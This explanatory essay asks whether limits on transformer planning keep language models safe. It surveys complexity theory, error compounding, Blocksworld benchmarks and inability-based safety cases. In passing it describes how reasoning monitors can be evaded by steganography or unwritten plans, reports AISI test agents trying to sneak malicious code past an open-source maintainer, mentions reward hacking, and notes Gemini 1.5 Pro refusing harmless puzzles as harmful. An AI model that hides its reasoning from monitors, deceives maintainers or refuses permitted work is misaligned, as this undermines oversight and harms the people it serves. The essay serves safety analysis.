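# Whether limits on planning keep language models safe, and what "safe for now" depends on

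## What does it mean for a language model to be too limited to plan something dangerous?

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies increasingly connect them to browsers, files and program code so they can carry out whole tasks. People who study the risks of these systems worry, among other things, that a model could work towards a harmful goal over many steps with nobody directing it. A common reply is that language models pick one word at a time and do not think ahead, so they cannot plot, sabotage or escape.

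The reply combines three separate claims: that models plan badly, that they cannot plan far ahead without writing the plan down where people can read it, and that they have no goals of their own to plan for. Any one of these could be true even if the other two are false. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how a language model works.

### How a model produces text

Nearly all leading models use a network design called the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). To produce a token, the network turns each token in the text so far into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's list, so that the numbers for "it", for example, come to reflect which noun "it" stands for. A second operation transforms each list separately. The network uses the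 last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. This whole process, from taking in the text to picking a token, is a forward pass. It repeats with the longer text to produce the next token. A model that works this way is autoregressive.

Two features of this matter for planning. The number of layers stays the same, so a forward pass contains the same number of consecutive steps whether the question is the capital of France or the best order for forty errands. And a result that only the last layer has worked out can get back to the first layer by one route, through the token that the software picked. (Later passes can draw on numbers from earlier passes, but only higher up the stack than the layer that computed them.)

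Developers got around the fixed depth by letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. Each token it writes goes back in as input, so the network can use intermediate results in later steps, much as a person uses scratch paper for long division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answers immediately gives "a sugar cube", while a model with a chain of thought tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the bean.

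### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, trains the network to predict enormous amounts of existing text, one token at a time. At each position, the training algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token, and the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

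Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which comes later, instead scores the model on tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems or programs that have to pass tests. The model produces a complete attempt, perhaps thousands of tokens long, and receives a score at the end. The algorithm then makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely, to raise the average score. In the simplest version, nobody scores the individual steps, so training favours early steps that lead to a good result much later. It also favours shortcuts that score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

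A trained model only produces text. The software around it, called the agent scaffold (some engineers say "harness"), turns it into an agent. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a newsletter issue on the state of agents in 2026, describes the loop at the core of nearly all such systems. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing rules and the list of available tools. The model then outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command or searching the web. The scaffold carries out or blocks any tool request, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. The model retains nothing between sessions, so the scaffold saves progress notes in files and adds them to the prompt at the start of the next session.

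### What a dangerous plan requires

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions based on how they are expected to help reach a goal. A lot of output that looks like planning doesn't meet this definition. A model that writes a sensible checklist for emigrating may have worked out the steps, or it may have reproduced the average of the many checklists in its training data, and nobody can tell which from the checklist alone. It is easier to tell when the circumstances are so unusual that the standard checklist would fail.

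Consider someone organising a family's move from Lisbon to Toronto. They need:

- A goal that stays put. The family should be living in Toronto before the school year starts.
- A model of the world, meaning some way to predict what each action leads to. A landlord will want proof of income, and the employer takes three weeks to write the letter.
- Enough lookahead to see how an early step constrains a late one. Whoever gives notice on the old flat before the visas arrive may spend August in a hotel.
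- Execution over many steps, for months, without losing track of which forms have gone off.
- Recovery from errors, because the consulate will return something and the removal firm may go bust.
- Access to the world: money, a phone, passports, a signature that counts.

The ability to recover from mistakes deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can make a long plan likely to succeed even if the planner gets no better at getting each step right the first time. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot fix mistakes will finish a 100-step plan about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If they catch and fix nine in ten mistakes, they will finish about 90% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which real ones often are not.

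A dangerous autonomous plan is a multi-step plan that would cause serious harm and that a system forms and pursues without a person directing each step. The threshold for "serious" is a matter of convention. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of a catastrophe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm, so the six outside reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

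A plan on that scale needs everything that the move to Toronto needs, and usually more, because people will try to stop it, whereas no one is trying to stop the family. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities such as deception, evasion of oversight, persuasion, and recognising a test as a test, alongside the ability to make and carry out plans. It sorts the preconditions for loss of control into capability, propensity (a tendency to use the capability harmfully) and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. The goal falls under propensity, access under environment, and everything between them on the list under capability.

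These ingredients also come from different sources. A user can type in the goal, the developer's training produces the world model and much of the lookahead, the scaffold adds memory and repeated turns, and whoever installs the agent supplies the passwords. So the finished system can have every item on the list even if the model alone lacks several.

Serious harm does not always require a plan. The same reviewers cite two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Proving that language models cannot plan would not make such accidents any less likely.

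### Three claims that give different kinds of safety

The claim that models plan badly is about their ability to look ahead, carry out a plan and recover when something goes wrong. If they plan badly enough, this is the most reassuring of the claims, because it holds whatever goal the system has and whether or not anyone is watching. It is also the one that ordinary business gradually undermines, even if nobody makes a mistake. Companies want to sell agents that finish long tasks, and an agent that can keep a software project on track for a week has much of the ability a harmful project would need.

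A model that cannot plan far without writing its plan down may still plan well when it does write. The readable text then protects people only if a person or a monitoring program reads it, recognises the plan and steps in before the harm is done. Clymer and colleagues discuss this under the name "externalized reasoning" and describe three ways it can fail. The model may not need to write the dangerous part down, it may hide information in innocent-looking text (steganography), or the plan may be so complicated that readers miss the danger even though nothing is hidden. They suggest checking for each failure by training a model to get past the readers in that way and seeing whether it succeeds. The protection also fails if the company stops looking at the logs.

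The claim that models have no goals of their own is about propensity rather than skill. An excellent planner with no goals would start nothing, but a user could give it a harmful goal, or a harmless one that harmful steps happen to serve. The closest argument in the safety literature is what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, which holds that a system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it robustly behaves as intended. That is a stronger claim, since it also requires the model to refuse to help with other people's harmful goals. Both claims could fail on a rare input that no tester tried, or when conditions in use differ from those in the test.

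The same change to a system can weaken one of these protections and strengthen another. Giving an agent a notes file helps it keep to a long plan, so bad planning protects people less, but it also puts more of the plan in text that people can read. Moving the reasoning out of text and into the network's internal numbers would not by itself give a model goals, but monitors could no longer read that reasoning. Outcome-based training could in principle improve planning and also shape what the system tends to pursue, because it rewards whatever gets results. So a finding about one claim does not carry over to the others, and models can get better at planning and still be safe as long as people are reading their reasoning.

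### The inability argument

Safety researchers have a formal version of the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm. They make it as part of a safety case, a practice that the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965 and that aviation, rail and other industries also use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

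Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments an AI developer could use in a safety case into four types, which they illustrate with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be a person who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe, which corresponds to deferring to AI advisers whose judgement has proved credible (deference).

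An inability argument claims that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any setting where it could realistically end up, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. It has six parts:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) identifies how users or the AI system itself could bring about the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The team designs safe stand-ins, called proxy tasks, such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
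3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on how to do them.
4. That extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system stays incapable for the whole deployment window, the period that the case covers, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the AI system.

One proxy task tests for the danger that a system gathers money and power on the internet. The system must set up an account without help on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs.

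This argument depends on limited planning ability in two ways. A system that plans badly will fail many proxy tasks. Limited planning also supports the sixth part of the argument, which has to address the risk that an AI system might come up with a strategy the red team never considered. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could argue against this possibility by testing how well the system plans. Underestimating a model's planning ability therefore weakens both parts of the argument.

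Red teams also won't find the best scaffold for every task, and better scaffolds have made existing models more capable before. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety, the gap between what a system can do and what it would need to do to cause serious harm. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that could barely stay on topic, had an enormous margin. They rate testing for dangerous capabilities, the usual support for an inability argument, as strong on practicality and on the confidence it can give. They rate it as weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

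### Never, not yet, and not in this configuration

An inability argument holds on a date, for a particular system, in a particular way of using it.

A claim that models are too limited to be dangerous applies only to the models of its time, which is easy to forget. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in August 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for irreversible loss of human control, so arguments based on capability tests were sufficient. Later that year, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through an inability argument for cyberattacks, noted that developers of current systems were largely relying on such arguments, often without spelling them out. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduced that work, added that confidence should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds. *Manipulation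 Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that "long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". Agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles. But the report drew on evidence from before December 2025, and it also found that the length of tasks agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continues, agents will eventually be able to operate autonomously for long periods, though nobody knows when.

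When a developer argues that a model is too limited to plan something dangerous, it can be hard to tell which system the argument covers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers could not establish whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant some teams at DeepMind or the whole of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees. Their most basic worry was how long the case would stay valid. Some of the abilities that would undermine it also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

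How a system is used can matter as much as the system itself. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and persuade its maintainer to approve it (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). The maintainer refused. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters on purpose. In a sealed environment, the same models could not have reached the maintainer.

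A language model may be unable to plan something dangerous in three different senses. It may be the kind of system that could never do it, as a cat could never organise a move to Toronto. It may be unable to do it yet, like a ten-year-old, in which case the limit is a measurement that holds only until the next model or the next round of training. Or it may be unable to do it in its current configuration, like an adult whose passport is stuck at the consulate. This third limit depends on what people have connected the model to, and an administrator can remove it in an afternoon without any advance in research. Clymer and colleagues define inability as something that has to hold in every realistic setting, so the third limit does not qualify. Relying on it is a control argument, which requires someone to keep the controls in place.

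Arguments about planning go wrong when people mistake one kind of limit for another. A sceptic shows that this year's models fail a puzzle and concludes that models of this type always will. A company runs a model in a locked-down test and concludes that the model is harmless. Stopping testing would be justified only if models of this type could never plan something dangerous, and to show that, the sceptic needs a proof about what a transformer can compute.

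## What do the mathematical limits of transformers rule out?

Computer scientists have proved that there are problems, including some planning problems, that a transformer cannot solve in a single forward pass, however large or well trained it is. The proofs rest on several assumptions. The most important is that the model gets only one pass, which is no longer true once it starts writing, because it runs another pass for each new token.

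### Sharing out the work

Complexity theorists prove results like these using circuits. A circuit is an idealised computer made of simple components called gates, connected by wires that run one way from input to output. Each gate combines the values on its incoming wires and passes on the result. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains depth as time. With one worker per gate, a circuit of depth 50 takes about 50 rounds of work, however many gates it has.

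Some jobs get much quicker with more workers. If 1,000 people each hold a receipt and want to know the total, they can add their amounts in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. They finish in ten rounds, and a million people would need only twenty. Other jobs barely speed up. A thousand bakers can't make a loaf much faster than one baker can, because the dough has to rise before anyone can bake it.

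Transformers are built for the first sort of job. Within a layer, the network processes every input token at once, which is a large part of why developers can train it on so many chips. But the layers run one after another, and a longer input doesn't add layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that circuits from a class called TC⁰ can do everything a forward pass can do. The depth of a TC⁰ circuit stays the same however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A single gate can check whether more than half of its inputs are 1.

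The proof replaces each layer of the transformer with a circuit of fixed depth that does the same job. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the gates must be able to count because attention averages over many tokens.

TC⁰ is a small class of problems. It includes adding a list of numbers, but probably not checking whether you can get from one address to another along one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a forward pass cannot solve perfectly on large inputs, including solving systems of linear equations, checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and planning. They suggest, more speculatively, that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

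### Why planning is hard to share out

The classic result about planning comes from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987), published thirty years before the transformer was introduced. A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning when the outcome of an action is uncertain. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each situation that could follow each action, and a reward. The planner has to find the best policy, a rule for what to do in every situation that makes the expected reward as high as possible.

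Suppose the consulate sends back one application in five, and the family moving from Lisbon to Toronto is deciding whether to give notice on their flat now. The best choice depends on how good or bad each possible situation next month would be, which depends on what they would do then, which in turn depends on the month after. The usual method starts at the end and works backwards. An ordinary computer can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Computer scientists call the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time P.

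Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy is complete for P, so it is at least as hard to parallelise as any other problem in P. If shallow circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in P, which most theorists strongly doubt.

When every action has a certain outcome, however, the problem is easy to divide among workers. They can find the best two-step routes between all pairs of situations, join those into four-step routes, then eight-step routes, and so on. Ten rounds cover plans of 1,024 steps. In principle, a network wide enough to hold all those routes could plan many steps ahead with few layers. The method fails when outcomes depend on chance, because there is no single route to join up; what the family does in October, for example, depends on what the consulate did in September.

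Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied planners who can see only part of their situation. Finding the best policy then becomes so hard that probably no efficient method exists, even for a planner who has had unlimited time to prepare. People can't solve such problems exactly either, but they still carry out complicated plans, such as moving abroad or robbing a bank.

### What the theorems assume

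The argument from Markov decision processes depends on the belief that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the argument would fail. The result for planning in general doesn't depend on that belief. The general planning problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists have proved that PSPACE contains problems outside TC⁰.

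The results are also asymptotic. They describe what happens when the network stays the same and the problem grows without end. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer might solve the same problems easily when the input is small, and the theorems don't give a length at which it has to start failing. A plan to break into a company's servers might have forty steps. Nothing in the proofs settles whether forty is a large number for a network with a hundred layers. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to put numbers on the depth of particular models, under the name opaque serial depth.)

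The limits also depend on numerical precision. Merrill and Sabharwal allow each number in the network a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, enough to identify any position in the text. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything relied on unlimited precision, which no real machine has. If the precision stays fixed as the text grows, as it does in practice, a forward pass falls into an even weaker class, whose circuits cannot take a majority vote.

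The assumption that matters most for safety is that a solution has to be exact and work every time. By this standard, a network that gets one input in a million wrong has not solved the problem, and a good plan does not count if a better one exists. But a criminal or a misbehaving AI system needs only one plan that works well enough in the situation at hand. For some problems, though, theorists have shown that even approximate answers are hard to compute.

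These results all concern a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude models that read their own previous output, as every chatbot does.

### What changes when the model writes

A year later, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens before it answers. The gain depends on how the number of these tokens grows with input length, *n*.

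| Tokens written before the answer | Rough scale for *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log *n* | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| *n* | 1,000 | Anything that only requires tracking which of a fixed set of states a process is in |
| *n*² | 1 million | Also whether one-way streets connect two addresses |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1 billion for *n*³ | Exactly the problems in P |

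The last row includes finding the best policy in a Markov decision process, the very problem that probably doesn't fit into a forward pass.

To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way the head moved, so the text takes the place of the tape. To work out which symbol is now under the head, the network adds up all the past moves to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. A few layers are enough because each forward pass carries out only one step.

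So a transformer that writes *t* tokens can simulate at least *t* steps of a Turing machine. It cannot do far more than that, since a Turing machine can reproduce the whole process in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps.

These theorems depend on assumptions. The construction uses an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest, and a slightly generalised version of a standard normalisation step. It also needs numerical precision that increases, though slowly, with the amount of text. However, Li and colleagues have shown that writing helps with serial problems even at finite precision, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). Writing a billion tokens to solve a problem of 1,000 tokens would cost too much to be practical, and Merrill and Sabharwal call polynomially many passes through a large model "likely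 intractable in practice".

The proof's biggest limitation is that it shows suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them. This weakens the theorem as evidence that models are dangerous, without supporting the idea that they are safe.

### Do errors pile up until long plans fail?

Another well-known argument is that even if a model can write, the writing itself leads it into error. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, wants to replace language models with systems built around a learned world model. He has argued that models producing one token after another are bound to drift off course. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, and a wrong step cannot be undone, the chance of still being right after *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

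This calculation gives a 100-step plan with a 1% error rate per step the 37% chance of success cited earlier, or about 90% if the planner fixes nine mistakes in ten. For a 1,000-step plan, the chances are about 0.004% and 37%. So even if we accept the argument's assumptions, there is no fixed limit on plan length. Cutting the rate of unrepaired errors to a tenth allows plans about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

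The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and clustered errors change the result. A model might make no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and get 10% of steps wrong on the tenth because it misunderstood the task. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, but it would finish 100 steps about 90% of the time, instead of the 37% expected with independent errors. Clustering helps the model carry out plans in this example, but it makes the model worse at checking its own work, because it will probably misunderstand the task again when it checks.

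LeCun's result depends most on the premise that a plan can't be repaired once it goes wrong. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) adds recovery to the calculation. Suppose that at each step, a plan on course goes wrong with probability *e*, and a plan off course recovers with probability *c*. In the long run, the plan will be off course a fraction *e*/(*c* + *e*) of the time. If *e* is 1% and recovery is impossible, that fraction is 100%, which is LeCun's result. If the model has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, the fraction is about 9%. With a 90% chance, it is about 1%, however long the plan gets.

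Futuhi and Sturtevant also have a result that supports LeCun. They proved that if irrelevant text keeps piling up in the model's input, the error rate climbs until the model does no better than random guessing, and long plans almost always fail. The theorem's conditions leave almost no room for recovery in that case, so I would not extend it to long transcripts in general. But it is a good reason to doubt that error rates stay constant, this time because they may rise.

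One way to catch errors is to generate each step several times and take the majority answer. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, calculates how much this helps. At a 5% error rate per step, a chain of reasoning can have only two steps before its chance of failure exceeds 10%. With three attempts per step it can have about 13 steps, and with five about 80. These figures again assume independent errors. In Guo's example of a 12-step legal check with a 3% error rate per step, three attempts per step should cut the chance of failure from 31% to 3.2%, but Guo puts the figure in deployment at 4.7% because the attempts tend to share mistakes.

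All of this assumes that the model can tell when something has gone wrong. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer trained only on short plans can learn to check longer ones. Checking a plan means making sure that every action is possible when its turn comes and that the last one reaches the goal. They proved that transformers can learn this for two kinds of planning problem. In one, actions can make new things true but never undo anything. In the other, every effect listed for an action changes something.

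Their example of the latter is a bag of coloured balls. If a red ball can be added only when the bag has none, and removed only when it has one, the model can tell whether the bag has a red ball by counting how many went in and how many came out, and transformers are good at counting. Counting no longer helps when an action may change nothing, like locking a door that is already locked. The model then has to find the last action that affected the door. Sarrof and colleagues proved that some problems of this kind fall outside the class for which they expect a transformer to learn a method that works at any length, and their experiments agreed with the theory.

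Many classical planning benchmarks belong to the easier kind, but real tasks often involve cases like the door that may already be locked. A model can get around this limit by writing down the door's state after every action, since that only requires tracking a fixed set of states, which the third row of the table covers. Whether it learns to do so again depends on training.

The compounding-error argument still applies where mistakes can't be undone. An agent can rerun a failed program, but it can't unsend an email or restore a backup it has wiped. If a plan has 20 steps that allow only one attempt, each with a 5% chance of failure, it succeeds at most 36% of the time, however good the agent is at fixing its other mistakes. Harmful plans probably have more such steps than ordinary ones, because people who discover a harmful plan will try to stop it. How much protection this gives depends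 on the error rate, which has to be measured again for each new model, and on whether people are monitoring the agent.

### Small models that carry out long plans

Futuhi and Sturtevant also tested how well transformers perform with external memory. They trained small models from scratch and ran each one in a loop with a store of text blocks. On each turn, the model reads a single block, which holds one instruction and everything needed to carry it out. It then writes the resulting actions, any new instructions, and a pointer to the next block. The input stays about the same length throughout, so irrelevant text never builds up.

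These models solved more than 99% of unseen problems in BlocksWorld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and in a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping part of it. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a tower of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models averaged 92% on towers of up to 15 disks when some of the instructions were new to them. Most failures came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers and disappeared once the researchers handled the arithmetic separately.

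A version that stored its instructions in a stack solved towers of up to 20 disks. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error and no errors were repaired, the model would have practically no chance of finishing. But its errors are not independent. The whole solution reuses a couple of hundred distinct instructions, and a model that has learned all of them correctly and always picks its most probable output will get them right every time.

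However, the model learned to carry out procedures that the researchers supplied. In BlocksWorld it puts all the blocks on the table and then builds the stacks it needs, which works but often takes more moves than necessary. A model trained on one such task cannot plan something unrelated, such as a burglary. The experiment refutes the claim that a transformer must go wrong partway through a long plan, but it leaves open whether a general-purpose model can work out such a plan without being given a procedure.

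### Is there a limit for a model that can write as much as it likes?

According to Guo's thesis, a transformer's number of layers and width limit how many reasoning steps it can do reliably, and no amount of training can raise that limit. Guo measured this "deterministic horizon" in twelve models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B, on long addition, logical proofs and finding a path through a grid, and puts it at between 19 and 31 steps.

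A matching bound limits the length of plans. It grows at most with the square of the number of layers multiplied by the logarithm of the width, and shrinks as each situation and action takes more bits to name. For a 32-layer model rearranging four blocks, Guo's formula allows plans of up to 89 steps, but the longest observed were 1.4 to 1.8 steps. Guo attributes part of the gap to five factors, such as a mismatch with the training data, which lower the prediction to about 31 steps. The rest is unexplained, so Guo calls the bound a "qualitative rather than quantitative predictor".

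Guo's argument has bigger problems than the size of the gap. The derivation assumes that each step starts with some error and that every layer amplifies errors at about the same rate. Guo also defines depth as the number of steps multiplied by the number of layers. By that definition, a 32-layer model with a horizon of 27 would reach its limit before finishing the first step, yet Guo compares the 27 with the number of steps. Finally, the measurements come from base models, which have been pre-trained but haven't had the reinforcement learning that teaches newer models to reason at length.

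The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Turing machine construction, in which a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed width carries out computations of any length without error. Guo's derivation is about how much information the network's internal state can carry, but in the construction the information is in the written text, where the network can look it up. So layers and width cannot set the ceiling by themselves. It has to come from the errors, which training can change. Guo does describe the horizon as a limit on what finite models achieve in practice, not on what the architecture can express, and exempts systems that delegate work to tools.

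Theorists have removed one of the main idealisations from the results on chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind that real models use, can simulate any Turing machine if they can write without limit and their precision grows with the logarithm of the length. Such a model can compute anything that any computer can, but it is still subject to the limits that apply to all computers. Some problems have no algorithm, and others, including the hardest forms of planning, would take too long to solve. These limits are not specific to language models, and they do not keep a capable human planner from doing serious harm.

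Real models can write only a limited amount. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, might hold 256,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels, and a scaffold that saves notes to files can extend that. These limits come from engineering and cost, and companies are working to raise them.

The theorems support only one of the three claims about safety, that a model cannot plan far without writing its plan down, and they don't establish how far it can plan without doing so. They give no reason to think that a model with room to write must plan badly. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the relation between these results and the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field. Until someone works that out, the only way to learn how well a particular model plans is to test it on planning tasks.

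## How well do language models plan when tested?

Much of the testing uses Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Futuhi and Sturtevant gave their small models. An arm rearranges lettered blocks by picking one up from the table, putting one down, stacking one on another, or unstacking one. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) specifies that the arm can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top.

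Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Completing either half of the goal first gets in the way of the other. If the arm moves C aside and puts A on B, it has to take them apart again, because it can't lift B while A is on top. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up at the bottom of a stack of three. A planner has to account for this conflict to find the plan that works, which has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

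### The same puzzle in disguise

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known sceptic about planning in language models. His group built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning problems whose answers a program can check action by action. The group's paper *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that neither GPT-3 nor InstructGPT, two OpenAI models from before ChatGPT, solved any problem with five blocks, although most problems in the set needed at most eight actions. Kambhampati argued in *Communications of the ACM* that nothing in the training or use of language models suggested they could do principled reasoning.

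Later models scored higher on the ordinary problems. The group suspected that these models were retrieving something close to a known solution instead of working one out, so they compared the results with those on Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version that changes only the words. In it, one object "craves" another instead of resting on it, and unstacking becomes "feasting". A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it searches through formal rules and doesn't rely on what the words mean.

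Language models did not. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best conventional model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no conventional model reached 5% on the disguised ones. People might find "feasting" confusing too, but they could translate it back if someone gave them the dictionary. When the researchers put the dictionary in the prompt, GPT-4 got only 10% right. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the disguised problems, claiming that an answer would be harmful.)

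That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% when random strings replaced the words, a version on which earlier models had scored zero.

o1-preview did much worse on bigger problems. Of 110 problems that needed 20 to 40 actions, it solved 23.6%, mostly the shorter ones. The researchers also altered 100 small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model correctly labelled 27 of them unsolvable but wrote a full plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

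The group's more recent work is about the intermediate text that models produce before they answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept as "beyond dispute" that this text seems to improve performance, but they object to calling it thinking. They argue that it often doesn't lead to the answer by any logic a reader could check. Kambhampati returned to the subject in an invited talk in July 2026, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*. Models now plan better, but if the group is right, it will be hard to catch a dangerous plan by reading a model's reasoning.

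### Where the scores stand now

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and later extended it to models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including delivering packages, running lifts and pushing crates around a warehouse. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, while PlanBench uses at most five. The models could not use tools, and any plan that worked counted. Three classical planners, including two winners of the field's 2023 competition, had half an hour per task.

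| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the tasks still lowers every capable model's score, but the scores no longer collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it sometimes identifies the original domain, such as the crate-pushing game Sokoban, which could help it recall solutions from training. It did this in four of the eight domains. In the other four, it still solved 134 disguised tasks, compared with 141 undisguised ones, so recall can't explain most of its score.

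GPT-5 produced a correct plan of 1,729 steps for operating a lift, which is further evidence against the idea that errors must accumulate. But long plans aren't always hard to find. A lift can fetch its passengers one after another, and in Blocksworld Gemini often used the same simple method as Futuhi and Sturtevant's models. Classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less computing power.

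Newer models also do well on PlanBench itself, though results vary. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of about 97% of problems across four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, and GPT-5-mini solved 76.6%. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than inside a planning pipeline, where it scored perfectly on three of the four sets.

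The claim that language models can't solve planning problems was fair for the models of 2023, but it has proved wrong as a claim about language models in general.

### Puzzles that still defeat them

Models do much worse on some newer tests. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random 8-puzzles. In an 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one gap, and the hardest positions take 31 moves to solve. The researchers asked each model for a complete list of moves. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens but could not run code.

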